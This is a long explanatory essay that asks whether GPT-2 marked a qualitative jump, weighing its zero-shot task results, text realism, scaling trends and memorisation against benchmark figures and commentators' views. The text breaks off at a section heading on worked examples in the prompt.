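# Was GPT-2 a qualitative jump? Zero-shot tasks, realistic text, scaling trends and memorisation

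## GPT-2 and the claim made for it

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI presented on 14 February 2019. A language model assigns probabilities to text, usually by predicting each piece of the text from the pieces before it. OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict text, using 40 GB of web pages. Its researchers reported that the model could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose. They also reported that it could answer questions about a passage, summarise news and translate a little, although nobody had trained it for any of these tasks.

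When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it described a "substantial qualitative jump" in the realism and coherence of generated text. The case for a jump rests on four claims: GPT-2 did tasks it had not been specifically trained to do, its samples read like human writing, larger versions scored steadily higher, and it had memorised little of the test material. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how language models work and what researchers had done with them before 2019.

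### Predicting the next token

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, introduce language models with the unfinished sentence "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...". Most people would expect "blue", "green" or "clear" to come next, and nobody would expect "refrigerator". A language model quantifies such expectations by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text, given any opening text. These probabilities add up to one.

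Researchers call the pieces tokens, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare word is split into several. Because the smallest tokens are single bytes, the model can assign a probability to any string, including misspellings, computer code and scripts that were rare in its training data.

Next-token predictions are enough to give the probability of a whole text. If a text x consists of the tokens s_1 to s_n, the chain rule of probability gives

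p(x) = ∏ p(s_i | s_1, ..., s_{i−1}), with i running from 1 to n.

The probability of a three-token text is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two. This rule is exact, but GPT-2 introduces error because it only estimates each factor and can take account of at most 1,024 tokens at once.

The same predictions let the model generate text. A person supplies an opening text, called the prompt. Software picks the next token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model on the longer text. It repeats these steps for as long as the person wants.

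Researchers measure how well a model predicts by looking at the probabilities it gives to the actual tokens of a text it was not trained on. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better. Suppose the sentence about Walden Pond ends with "clear and still", and a model gives those three words the probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e to the power 1.39, which is 4. The model has done as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over four words at every step. If it had given "still" a probability of only 1/1000, the perplexity would have been 20, so one badly predicted word can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text.

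Perplexities are comparable only when they are calculated on the same text and per the same unit. A word split into three tokens has a separate loss for each token, so perplexity per word differs from perplexity per token. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues therefore computed the log-probability of each whole test text, then divided it by the number of words, characters or bytes, depending on which unit earlier researchers had used.

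### Language models before GPT-2

A model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. These start at more or less random values. For each stretch of text, the training procedure changes them slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with more parameters can store more regularities but requires more computation.

GPT-2 is a transformer, a kind of neural network that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention first mixes information from other positions into the vector at each position, with weights that depend on the tokens there. A small network then transforms each vector separately. In the GPT models, a mask limits self-attention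 to the current and earlier positions, because a network with access to later ones could copy the token it has to predict. After the last layer, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Older recurrent networks pass along a running summary of the text one token at a time. The transformer's main advantage over them is that self-attention gives it direct access to a word several hundred tokens back.

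In 2018 researchers usually got useful work out of such a network by training it on general text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it again on labelled examples of one task. OpenAI built its first GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) this way. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. For each task they then added a new output layer and continued training on that task's dataset. One task was textual entailment, where the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers joined the two sentences into a single sequence with a separator between them and trained the network to output the right label. The labelled datasets ranged from about 2,500 to about 550,000 examples.

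The method beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. When the researchers left out the general training and trained the same network on the labelled examples alone, the average score across eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. BERT, which Devlin and colleagues published later in 2018, also combined general training with fine-tuning, but it used the words on both sides of a gap, while GPT used only those on the left. Both models needed a labelled dataset and another round of training for each new task.

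Zero-shot use drops that second stage. Strictly, a model does a task zero-shot when it has had no training on that task's dataset and the prompt contains no worked examples. In few-shot use, the prompt contains a handful of worked examples, but the model's parameters still do not change. For summaries, Radford, Wu and colleagues put "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and had GPT-2 continue the text, which is zero-shot in the strict sense. For translation, they first listed pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, and for factual questions they began with sample questions and answers. Both are few-shot by the strict definition, though the paper also calls them "zero-shot". OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), defines the term only by the absence of training on task-specific data.

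Before GPT-2, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues had already tried the first GPT on four tasks without fine-tuning. To judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. Performance on these makeshift tests rose steadily during general training. The first GPT therefore already had a weak ability to do some tasks without task-specific training. The 2019 paper added a much wider set of tests and a much larger model.

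### WebText and the four models

Radford and colleagues reasoned that predicting the next word could teach a model tasks such as translation, because people on the web often demonstrate these tasks without meaning to. One page in their training data gives the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its English translation, "Patented without government warranty". A model that predicts the English words well from the French ones is, in that instance, translating. More generally, if the instruction, the input and the answer can all be written as one sequence of text, predicting the answer is part of predicting the text. The researchers speculated that a large enough model would begin to pick up such tasks because doing so improves its predictions, and they set out to test this. They wanted training text from as many domains as possible, whereas most earlier language models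 had learned from a single domain, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction.

The team built its own collection of web pages, WebText, because it found much of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, unintelligible. They took every outbound link on the discussion site Reddit that had received at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes, treating this as a sign that somebody had found the page interesting, educational or funny. This gave 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning up, they had slightly over 8 million documents, none from a link posted after December 2017. They removed all Wikipedia pages because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret. They also filtered out pages not in English, though about 10 MB of French remained, mostly in small fragments like the patent notice.

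On this collection they trained four models of the same general design.

| Parameters, as first published | Corrected count | Layers | Numbers per token vector | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 768 | February 2019 |
| 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | May 2019 |
| 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | August 2019 |
| 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | November 2019 |

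There are two sets of parameter counts because the original figures contained an error, as OpenAI later explained in the notes to its published code. The difference is too small to affect any comparison between the models. In the paper, GPT-2 refers only to the largest model, though people soon used the name for all four. The smallest is the same size as the first GPT, and the second smallest is the same size as the largest version of BERT.

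OpenAI called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. The researchers made only modest design changes. They rearranged some of the normalisation steps that keep the numbers inside the network in a workable range, enlarged the vocabulary and doubled the length of text the model can take in from 512 tokens to 1,024. If GPT-2 did mark a jump, it came mostly from size and data. Comparing it with the first GPT cannot separate these two causes, because both changed at once and the training text also changed from novels to web pages. The four WebText models allow a cleaner comparison because they shared their training text and differed mainly in size.

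### The announcement and its wording

OpenAI opened its announcement by saying that the model wrote "coherent paragraphs of text", achieved top scores on many language modelling tests, and could do "rudimentary" reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation. It published the paper and the smallest model that day but withheld the larger ones, citing the danger that people would use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Over the next nine months it released them in order of size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this process as a way to allow time for studying the risks. With the last release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The phrase "too dangerous to release" appears in the headline of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator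 that was too dangerous to release?* (2019), but not in the announcement. OpenAI based its decision to withhold the models on a judgement about misuse rather than a measurement of how far GPT-2 had moved beyond its predecessor.

The words "qualitative jump" come from one of the samples in OpenAI's announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, and the main text does not use them either. A copy saved by the Wayback Machine in February 2023 shows eight samples, each with a prompt written by a person and a continuation written by the model. The best known is about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The fourth prompt, which is about GPT-2 itself, explains next-word prediction and says that the first GPT needed fine-tuning, while much larger models trained on more diverse text begin to learn tasks without it. Its last sentence adds that these systems show "a substantial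 qualitative jump in the realism and coherence of generated text". The model's continuation, labelled as its first try, begins by referring to a figure that is not included.

This prompt probably counts as a claim, although the unicorn prompt plainly does not. It describes OpenAI's own model in OpenAI's own voice, and most of it restates what the announcement says elsewhere. The main text also makes a similar boast, describing samples "of unprecedented quality". But because the prompt was written as input for a demonstration, it is weaker evidence of a considered position than a sentence in the paper's abstract would be, and quoting it as OpenAI's formal finding overstates its standing.

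The sentence also claims less than its later reputation suggests. It is about generated text and does not assert a jump in reasoning, knowledge or general capability. The prompt deals with the tasks separately and says only that large models "begin to learn" them. OpenAI gave no score for realism or coherence, and the page shows no output from the first GPT to compare with the new samples.

The researchers were more careful about the tasks. Four of the paper's six authors (Radford, Wu, Dario Amodei and Sutskever) also signed the announcement, so the difference in tone does not reflect a disagreement between scientists and a publicity department. In the paper they called the results suggestive as research but wrote that for practical purposes GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able". They added that on many practical tasks it was undoubtedly no better than chance. In the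 abstract they described performance across tasks as improving in a "log-linear fashion" with the model's capacity, meaning that multiplying the model's size by a given factor brings a roughly equal gain each time. They reported this steady improvement in the same week as the talk of a jump.

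## What a qualitative jump could mean

Taken as premises, the four claims made for GPT-2 give the following argument:

1. One model does many tasks for which nobody trained it.
2. Its text is close to human quality.
3. Its scores rise steadily with its size.
4. Memorised text explains little of this.

Therefore GPT-2 is a qualitative jump.

OpenAI never stated the argument in quite this form. The first two premises support the conclusion only if the fourth is true. If GPT-2 had stored the test answers and long passages of other people's prose, it would still have scored well and produced realistic text, but nobody could have inferred much about how it would handle new material. The third premise seems to conflict with the conclusion, because a steady rise sounds like the opposite of a jump.

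Whether the steady rise supports or weakens the argument depends on what "qualitative jump" means. It could mean a break from the earlier rate of progress, a break in the curve of scores against model size, a new kind of ability, crossing a threshold that matters to users, or a change of method in which one model replaces many. A model can be a jump in one of these senses without being a jump in the others.

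### A break with the earlier rate of progress

In this sense GPT-2 was a jump if it improved on earlier models by much more than the trend up to 2018 would have led people to expect. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future course of AI, devised a way to measure such breaks. For AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, its researchers collected historical cases of sudden technological progress and asked how many years early each advance had arrived. If the last record was y_0 in year t_0, the new one is y_1 in year t_1, and progress had been running at r units a year, then

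discontinuity in years = (y_1 − y_0)/r − (t_1 − t_0).

AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group counts 10 to 100 years as moderate and anything above 100 as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was regular enough that the new point clearly falls outside it, which is a matter of judgement.

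Whether something counts as a jump can depend heavily on what one measures and how one extends the old trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per dollar. The steamship Great Eastern was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which speeds up faster.

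None of AI Impacts' 21 case studies covers language models. Two concern AI, one on chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the other on AlexNet, the neural network that won an image recognition contest in 2012 and drew much of the field into deep learning. Neither contains a discontinuity of more than ten years. The group had only two years of earlier contest results to compare AlexNet with, so this is thin evidence about the trend. Still, the AlexNet case suggests that a system can redirect a field without scoring ten years ahead of the trend on the obvious measure.

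Applying the measure to GPT-2 would require a dated series of records on the same test, and the result would vary from test to test. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 cut the best perplexity on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, from 99 to 8.6, but that the record on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fell only from 18.3 to 17.48. A large improvement may also mean that few people had been working on that test.

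In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations on two standard text collections from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. At that rate, training a familiar design with a hundred times the usual computation, or about 6.6 doublings, would bring the same gain as about 4.4 years of better algorithms alone. This falls well short of even a moderate discontinuity. However, the 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and at the slow end the same increase in computation would match about 12 years of better algorithms. Computing budgets were also growing, which would have shortened the wait for the same gain. Given how much larger GPT-2 was than the first GPT, a lead of a few years seems likelier than one of several decades.

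None of the four premises is about the rate of progress before 2019, so none bears directly on this sense. Anyone arguing that GPT-2 was a qualitative jump in this sense needs another premise.

### A break in the curve against size

Researchers can also look for a break in the trend across model sizes instead of across years. They train several models of one design on the same text and plot their scores against the logarithm of size. There is a break if the small models do no better than guessing and a larger one suddenly does well, or if the largest scores far above the line through the others. If each doubling in size raises the score by roughly the same amount, there is no break.

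Radford and colleagues described the improvement as log-linear, so anyone who accepts the third premise at face value should reject the conclusion that GPT-2 was a jump of this kind. The evidence is limited, however, because there were only four models and the largest was about 13 times the size of the smallest. A break outside that range would not have shown up. Researchers later coined the term "emergent ability" for an ability that seems absent in smaller models and appears sharply in larger ones.

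Performance can jump from one year to the next even when it improves smoothly with model size. If each doubling in size brings the same gain and someone pays for four doublings at once, the best result jumps within a year. That jump comes from a decision to spend more, and it doesn't appear when performance is plotted against size.

### A new kind of ability

On this reading, GPT-2 could do something earlier models could not do at all. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that earlier models did no better than guessing on the same prompts, while GPT-2 did clearly better on questions whose answers it could not have copied. Even weak success by an earlier model would refute the claim, as would proof that GPT-2 had memorised the answers. The premises about zero-shot tasks and memorisation are therefore both essential. The premise about realistic text helps only if fluent prose is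 evidence of something beyond fluency, which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient.

Almost anything is new if one describes it narrowly enough. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of Xootr scooters, whose number presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. Measured in years gained, that is an infinite amount of progress in one step. Broader categories, such as scooters, go from zero to one much more rarely. AI Impacts leaves these zero-to-one changes out of its count of discontinuities and treats them separately.

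Whether GPT-2 had a new ability also depends on how narrowly the ability is described. Summarising a news article when prompted with "TL;DR:" may well have been new in 2019, but that ability is too narrow to matter much. Doing a task without training on its dataset is broad enough to be interesting, but the first GPT could already do that to some extent, for instance when it judged film reviews. For GPT-2 to be a qualitative jump in this sense, it needs an ability that is broad enough to matter and that the first GPT lacked. Writing several paragraphs that stay on one subject is a plausible candidate, but OpenAI did not test it.

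### A threshold that matters to users

A small improvement can make a large difference to someone who needs a certain level of quality, if it brings the model up to that level. To test for this kind of jump, one has to name the use and the required standard beforehand, then check whether GPT-2 meets the standard and its predecessors do not. Otherwise, one can nearly always find some threshold that a new model has just passed.

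It also matters whether a person picks the results. OpenAI reported that GPT-2 produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar subjects, such as Brexit or The Lord of the Rings, and did worse on technical or obscure ones. If the tries are independent, five samples on a familiar subject will include at least one reasonable one 97% of the time. With a model that succeeds one time in ten, the figure is 41%. GPT-2 could therefore be good enough for a propagandist with time to choose, but useless for a news service that publishes the first sample unread, since about half its articles would fail even on familiar subjects.

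OpenAI reasoned this way when it released the 345-million-parameter model in May 2019. Among other things, it considered how easily users could get coherent text from each size of model and what role people played in producing the text. It judged the risk of misuse to be substantially lower than for the largest model. So the company saw a difference between the two sizes that mattered to users, even though its researchers had described improvement with size as steady.

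If a qualitative jump means a jump in what people can use a model for, the main evidence is GPT-2's realistic text. Its zero-shot results matter for uses such as translation and summaries, but OpenAI's researchers judged zero-shot performance far from usable, which rules out most of those uses. How much memorisation matters depends on the user. A novelist would object to copied paragraphs, while somebody who wants the capital of France would not care whether the model memorised it.

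### A change of method

Radford and colleagues wrote that existing systems were "narrow experts" and that they wanted to build "competent generalists", which would do many tasks, eventually without anybody having to create and label a training dataset for each one. GPT-2 could be a jump in this sense even with mediocre scores, because it would matter for showing another way to build systems.

The first premise, that one model can stand in for many, is indispensable here. The third gives a reason to pursue the method before it outperforms the alternatives. OpenAI did so, expecting the scores to rise further with more computation and data. The fourth matters because a model that had only memorised its answers would not help with a task new to it.

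The deciding evidence is whether other people adopt the method, which nobody could have known in February 2019. OpenAI itself still expected fine-tuning to help GPT-2. In 2019, Quanta Magazine covered BERT, then a groundbreaking system, without once using the phrase "large language model". Five and a half years later, such models were everywhere, and their growth had surprised many language researchers (Quanta Magazine, 2025). The method did change, and GPT-2 was an early demonstration of the new one, when that method was still too weak to replace the old one.

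### An invented example

The table gives made-up scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25 points out of 100. Laboratory X trains its models on the test's own dataset, as everybody did before. Laboratory Y trains one general model and tries it on the test without further training.

| System | Year | Parameters | Trained on this task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record holder | 2016 | 100 million | Yes | 40 |
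| Record holder | 2017 | 100 million | Yes | 42 |
| Record holder | 2018 | 100 million | Yes | 44 |
| X small | 2019 | 400 million | Yes | 56 |
| X medium | 2019 | 800 million | Yes | 62 |
| X large | 2019 | 1,600 million | Yes | 68 |
| Y small | 2019 | 400 million | No | 32 |
| Y medium | 2019 | 800 million | No | 36 |
| Y large | 2019 | 1,600 million | No | 40 |

X large is a break with earlier progress over time. The record had been rising by 2 points a year, so its gain of 24 points in one year equals 12 years of progress at that rate, a discontinuity of 11 years. There is no break when scores are plotted against size, since every doubling adds 6 points and the 2018 record lies on the same line. The ability is not new either, since the 2016 system already scored well above guessing. X large is the first system good enough for a user who needs 65 points, but it still falls short for one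 who needs 80.

Y large scores below the 2018 record, and each doubling adds a steady 4 points, so it is not a jump by either measure. But if no earlier system had scored above chance without training on the task, Y has a new ability. If the same model can also do fifty other tests, it may be the start of a new method.

GPT-2 stayed far behind specialised systems on tasks such as summarisation and translation. It set records on tests of language modelling, although it had not trained on those tests' datasets.

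### Three verdicts on GPT-2

Within days of the announcement, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called the results "interesting but not surprising" and said they followed the direction the whole research community was already taking after systems such as BERT. He thought any of tens of equally strong labs could have been expected to make a similar step within a month or two. He disputed the idea that OpenAI had done something different in kind from everybody else, and the press coverage also annoyed him. His judgement therefore concerns the rate of progress and the method of research, and he did not deny that the samples stayed coherent for longer than earlier ones.

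In his February 2019 essay "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, was struck that a program trained only to predict text had picked up tasks nobody had taught it. The SSC Podcast (2019) includes his reply to a machine learning researcher who had called GPT-2 a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher". Alexander imagines a series of plagiarists. The worst copies a sentence word for word, a better one changes a few words, and a still better one rewrites the sentence. The best keeps only the underlying idea, and at that point people stop calling it plagiarism. He thought GPT-2 and human writers were both on this scale, with GPT-2 lower down.

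Slate Star Codex's companion post, *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, argues that a program cannot model language without modelling the world. It also concedes that the details are a mess. For example, GPT-2's battle scene from Middle-earth is inconsistent about whether there are one or two Rings.

These claims are about ability and are compatible with Lipton's, because a step that every expert expected can still produce a program that does something new.

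Alexander's later evidence shows only that one network design suits many kinds of data, not that one trained model can do many tasks. *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (Slate Star Codex, 2020) describes GPT-2 writing poems and folk tunes and playing a passable game of chess against him, and presents this as the work of a general pattern-recogniser that takes in and puts out text. But in each case somebody had first used the older method of fine-tuning, training the model further on poems, tunes or records of chess games. Alexander ended the post unsure how impressed to be.

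In May 2020, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, compared it with its successor. *GPT-3* (nostalgebraist, 2020) calls GPT-2 "(arguably) a fundamental advance" and GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". The increase in parameters cannot explain this ranking, since GPT-2 had five times as many as BERT, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, had ten times as many as the largest model listed before it. His reason was that GPT-2 had shown how powerful much bigger transformers were before people knew it, and by 2020 everybody knew. He valued the zero-shot results for how far performance exceeded preparation, as with a child prodigy.

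Lipton and nostalgebraist disagree about whether researchers already knew in early 2019 that making transformers much bigger would work this well. OpenAI's statements support Lipton on one point, since the company said that other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results. A model with 8 billion parameters followed in 2019, which shows that others could scale up, but its builders had already seen GPT-2 and might not have tried otherwise. Predictions written down before February 2019 would be better evidence. Without them, I lean towards nostalgebraist, because researchers may have had the means to build a much larger model without knowing how well it would work.

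In 2020, nostalgebraist found GPT-2's zero-shot tricks "weird and goofy" and assumed that nobody would work that way in practice. He changed his mind in a later review of his own post, admitting that OpenAI had meant the idea seriously and that its release of GPT-3 as a service for outside developers had "blindsided" him. He also withdrew his complaint about the name GPT-3 and said he had been too confident that bigger transformers are fundamentally like smaller ones, though he still believed it. He stood by most of his criticism of the GPT-3 paper.

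Alexander and the researcher who wrote to him also have a real disagreement about what GPT-2 does when it produces a good answer. Settling it requires looking at the tasks themselves and at how much of each answer was already in the training text. Neither the dates of earlier records nor the later success of the method can settle it.

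## Tasks performed without task-specific training

### How next-word prediction can include a task

A program built for one task, such as translating English into French, estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given the English one. A general system might have to translate a news article, summarise it or answer a question about it, and each task calls for a different output from the same input. Radford and colleagues therefore reasoned that a general system should model p(output | input, task).

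Earlier researchers had often built the task into the network, for instance by giving each task its own encoder and decoder. In 2018 McCann and colleagues instead specified the task in words. They wrote a translation example as the sequence "translate to french", English text, French text, and a reading comprehension example as "answer the question", document, question, answer. A single model learned many tasks in this format. A language model can in principle learn from the same sequences without anyone marking which part is the answer.

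This follows from the training loss. Let t be the description of the task, a the input, b the output and q the model's probabilities. By the chain rule,

−log q(t, a, b) = −log q(t, a) − log q(b | t, a).

Supervised training minimises only the last term, the loss on the answer, while language-model training minimises the whole sum. Averaged over all text, each term is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often the text occurs. A model with the lowest possible loss on whole sequences would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the answers.

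That holds for a perfect predictor, but it doesn't show how well a finite model learns any given task. Training fits a model's limited parameters to whatever reduces the total loss most, and rare tasks contribute very little to that total. WebText's 10 MB of French was only one part in 4,000 of the dataset. If GPT-2 had cut its loss on French by one unit per byte, its average loss over WebText would have fallen by only 0.00025. The same parameters would have been better used on English if they lowered the average loss by more than that.

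Radford and colleagues wrote that the problem becomes whether training can reach the optimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments with neatly formatted tasks, sufficiently large language models learned several tasks at once, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Web text is far messier, and all four WebText models still underfitted their training text, so none was near the optimum.

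A model that learns tasks from examples on web pages will also learn some of their mistakes. Even a perfect predictor would give the answers that the pages give, whether or not they are right. The paper lists some of the translations that WebText happens to contain. One gives "Je ne suis pas un imbecile" for "I'm not a fool". Another gives the ungrammatical "As-tu aller au cinéma?" for "Did you go to the movies?"

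### Records in language modelling

The researchers first measured how well GPT-2 predicts text from eight standard test collections. It beat the best published results on seven of them.

| Test | Measure | Previous best | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Perplexity (lower is better) | 99.8 | 8.63 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | Accuracy | 85.7% | 93.30% |
| Children's Book Test, named entities | Accuracy | 82.3% | 89.05% |
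| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 39.14 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 46.54 | 35.76 |
| enwik8 | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| text8 | Bits per character (lower is better) | 1.08 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 18.3 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 21.8 | 42.16 |

Most of these tasks tested GPT-2 on what it was trained to do, predicting text, but with text from other sources. Its record scores show that what it learned from web pages carries over to encyclopedia articles and novels, which is a weaker result than carrying over to a different task.

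The size of each of GPT-2's gains depends heavily on how much training text the earlier models had. GPT-2's perplexity is almost the same on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, both of which consist of Wikipedia articles. But the earlier record was more than twice as high on WikiText-2 as on WikiText-103, because WikiText-2 has only about two million tokens of training text, while WikiText-103 has about a hundred million words. As a result, GPT-2 improved on the WikiText-103 record by only 0.82 perplexity points, far less than on WikiText-2.

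The standard test collections contain artefacts of old text processing, such as punctuation split off from words, that hardly ever occur on web pages. Radford and colleagues wrote "de-tokenizers" to undo much of this, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The procedure is legitimate, since it is reversible and the probabilities remain valid, and the researchers openly called it a simple form of adaptation to the test. But even a 2.5-point improvement is three times GPT-2's margin on WikiText-103, so GPT-2 would probably have missed that record without the de-tokenizers.

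On the One Billion Word benchmark, GPT-2's perplexity was nearly double the record low. The benchmark is the largest of the eight collections, so models trained specifically on it had plenty of data. Its creators also shuffled the sentences, which removes the long-range structure that GPT-2 used well.

GPT-2 set an accuracy record on LAMBADA, the last-word test, only with a filter based on knowledge of the task. Without the filter, it got 52.66% of the words right, far above the 19% of earlier language models but below the overall record of 59.23%, held by a system that could choose only words from the passage. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers could have continued the sentence but not ended it. The researchers then blocked common function words, as a rough way of requiring a word that could end the sentence, and accuracy rose to 63.24%.

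In the Children's Book Test, the model picks the missing word in a sentence from ten candidates. GPT-2 came close to human accuracy, which OpenAI reports as 96% on common nouns and 92% on names.

### Pronouns, questions, summaries and translations

The other tests are further from plain prediction, and the results are much more mixed.

| Task | Measure | GPT-2 | Simple baseline | Best system at the time |
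|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Accuracy | 70.70% | 50% (guessing) | 63.7% |
| CoQA, questions about a passage | F1 | 55 | | Close to 89 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | Average ROUGE | 21.40 | 20.98 (three random sentences) | 32.75 |
| English to French | BLEU | 5 | Slightly above 5 (word-by-word substitution) | |
| French to English | BLEU | 11.5 | | 33.5 (without translated training pairs) |
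| Natural Questions | Exact match | 4.1% | 1.0% (commonest answer per question type) | 30% to 50% |

A Winograd schema tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" must be the trophy, but a reader needs to know something about trophies and suitcases to work that out. GPT-2's answer was whichever reading it gave the higher probability. It scored 70.70%, which was a record, though people score above 92%.

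The test has only 273 questions, however. GPT-2 answered 193 correctly and the previous record holder 174, so the seven-point gain amounts to 19 questions. The standard error of GPT-2's score is √(0.707 × 0.293 / 273), or about 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 65% to 76%, clearly above guessing. The lead over the older system is less certain. If the two systems' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points and the lead would be 1.75 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Both systems answered the same questions, so their errors were probably correlated, which would make the true uncertainty smaller, but calculating it would require both sets of answers. Overlap with the training text affected very few of the questions.

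CoQA consists of conversations about a passage, including questions such as "Why?" that depend on earlier ones. Its F1 score measures the word overlap between a model's answers and human answers. GPT-2 scored 55, matching or beating three of the four baseline systems, all of which had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. This is probably the paper's strongest evidence that a language model can learn a useful task without being explicitly trained on it. But Radford and colleagues noticed that GPT-2 often relied on simple retrieval rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

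Two of the selected examples show other patterns in GPT-2's answers. One passage describes an Olympic torch relay that went up Mount Everest. When asked whether the runners climbed any mountains, GPT-2 answered "Everest". This reply is sensible but earns no credit because it shares no words with "yes", the answer most people gave. The other passage is about a secretary who lives in Sweden. When asked where she lives, GPT-2 answered "Stockholm", a plausible guess that the passage doesn't support.

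For summaries, the researchers used ROUGE, which counts the words and word sequences a summary shares with one written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.40, barely above the 20.98 for three sentences picked at random from the article. On two-word sequences it did slightly worse than the random sentences (8.27 against 8.63). Taking the article's first three sentences averaged 31.55. Random sentences have an advantage because they reuse the article's wording, while GPT-2 wrote its own. But GPT-2 also confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. Given an article that opens with a Yemeni grandmother whose family has fled an air raid, it wrote three accurate-sounding sentences about the war and left the family out.

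In the same experiment, removing "TL;DR:" from the end of the article lowered GPT-2's score from 21.40 to 15.03. Since nothing else changed, the prompt made the continuation more like a summary. GPT-2 had evidently learned that a summary follows "TL;DR:", though it had not learned to write summaries well.

GPT-2 translated better from French into English than from English into French. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically compiled bilingual word list. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several earlier systems that had learned without translated pairs but was far below the best of them, at 33.5. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, since the French left in WebText was about 500 times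 less than such systems normally used.

GPT-2 scored higher translating from French into English than from English into French, largely because of its command of English. In one French sentence, a free hernia operation will let a man work again. In GPT-2's translation, somebody had promised him an "operation gratuity", which "would not allow him to travel". The translation is nearly grammatical, but it reverses the meaning and turns "travailler" ("to work") into "travel". When translating into French, the model kept repeating "j'ai réussi" ("I succeeded").

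GPT-2 got 4.1% of answers exactly right on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, without any documents to consult. Systems that searched for relevant documents reached 30% to 50%. Radford tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, or 17 counting three he felt he should have known.

The probability GPT-2 gave its answers was a good guide to their accuracy. Of the 1% of questions on which it was most confident, it answered 63.1% correctly, compared with about 3.5% of the rest. It was confident that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, which is correct, but also that California is the largest US state by area, which is wrong. Asked which state borders Montana to the west, it answered Montana. GPT-2 had stored some well-known facts and could retrieve them in response to a question, but it was far from being able to answer questions in general.

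Only some of these results support the claim that one model does many tasks. The Winograd and CoQA scores support it, while French-to-English translation and the most confident factual answers support it more weakly. In summarisation and translation into French, GPT-2 produced the right kind of output, but trivial methods could match its quality. Identifying a task and doing it well seem to be separate abilities, and GPT-2 was better at identifying tasks.

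### Worked examples in the prompt

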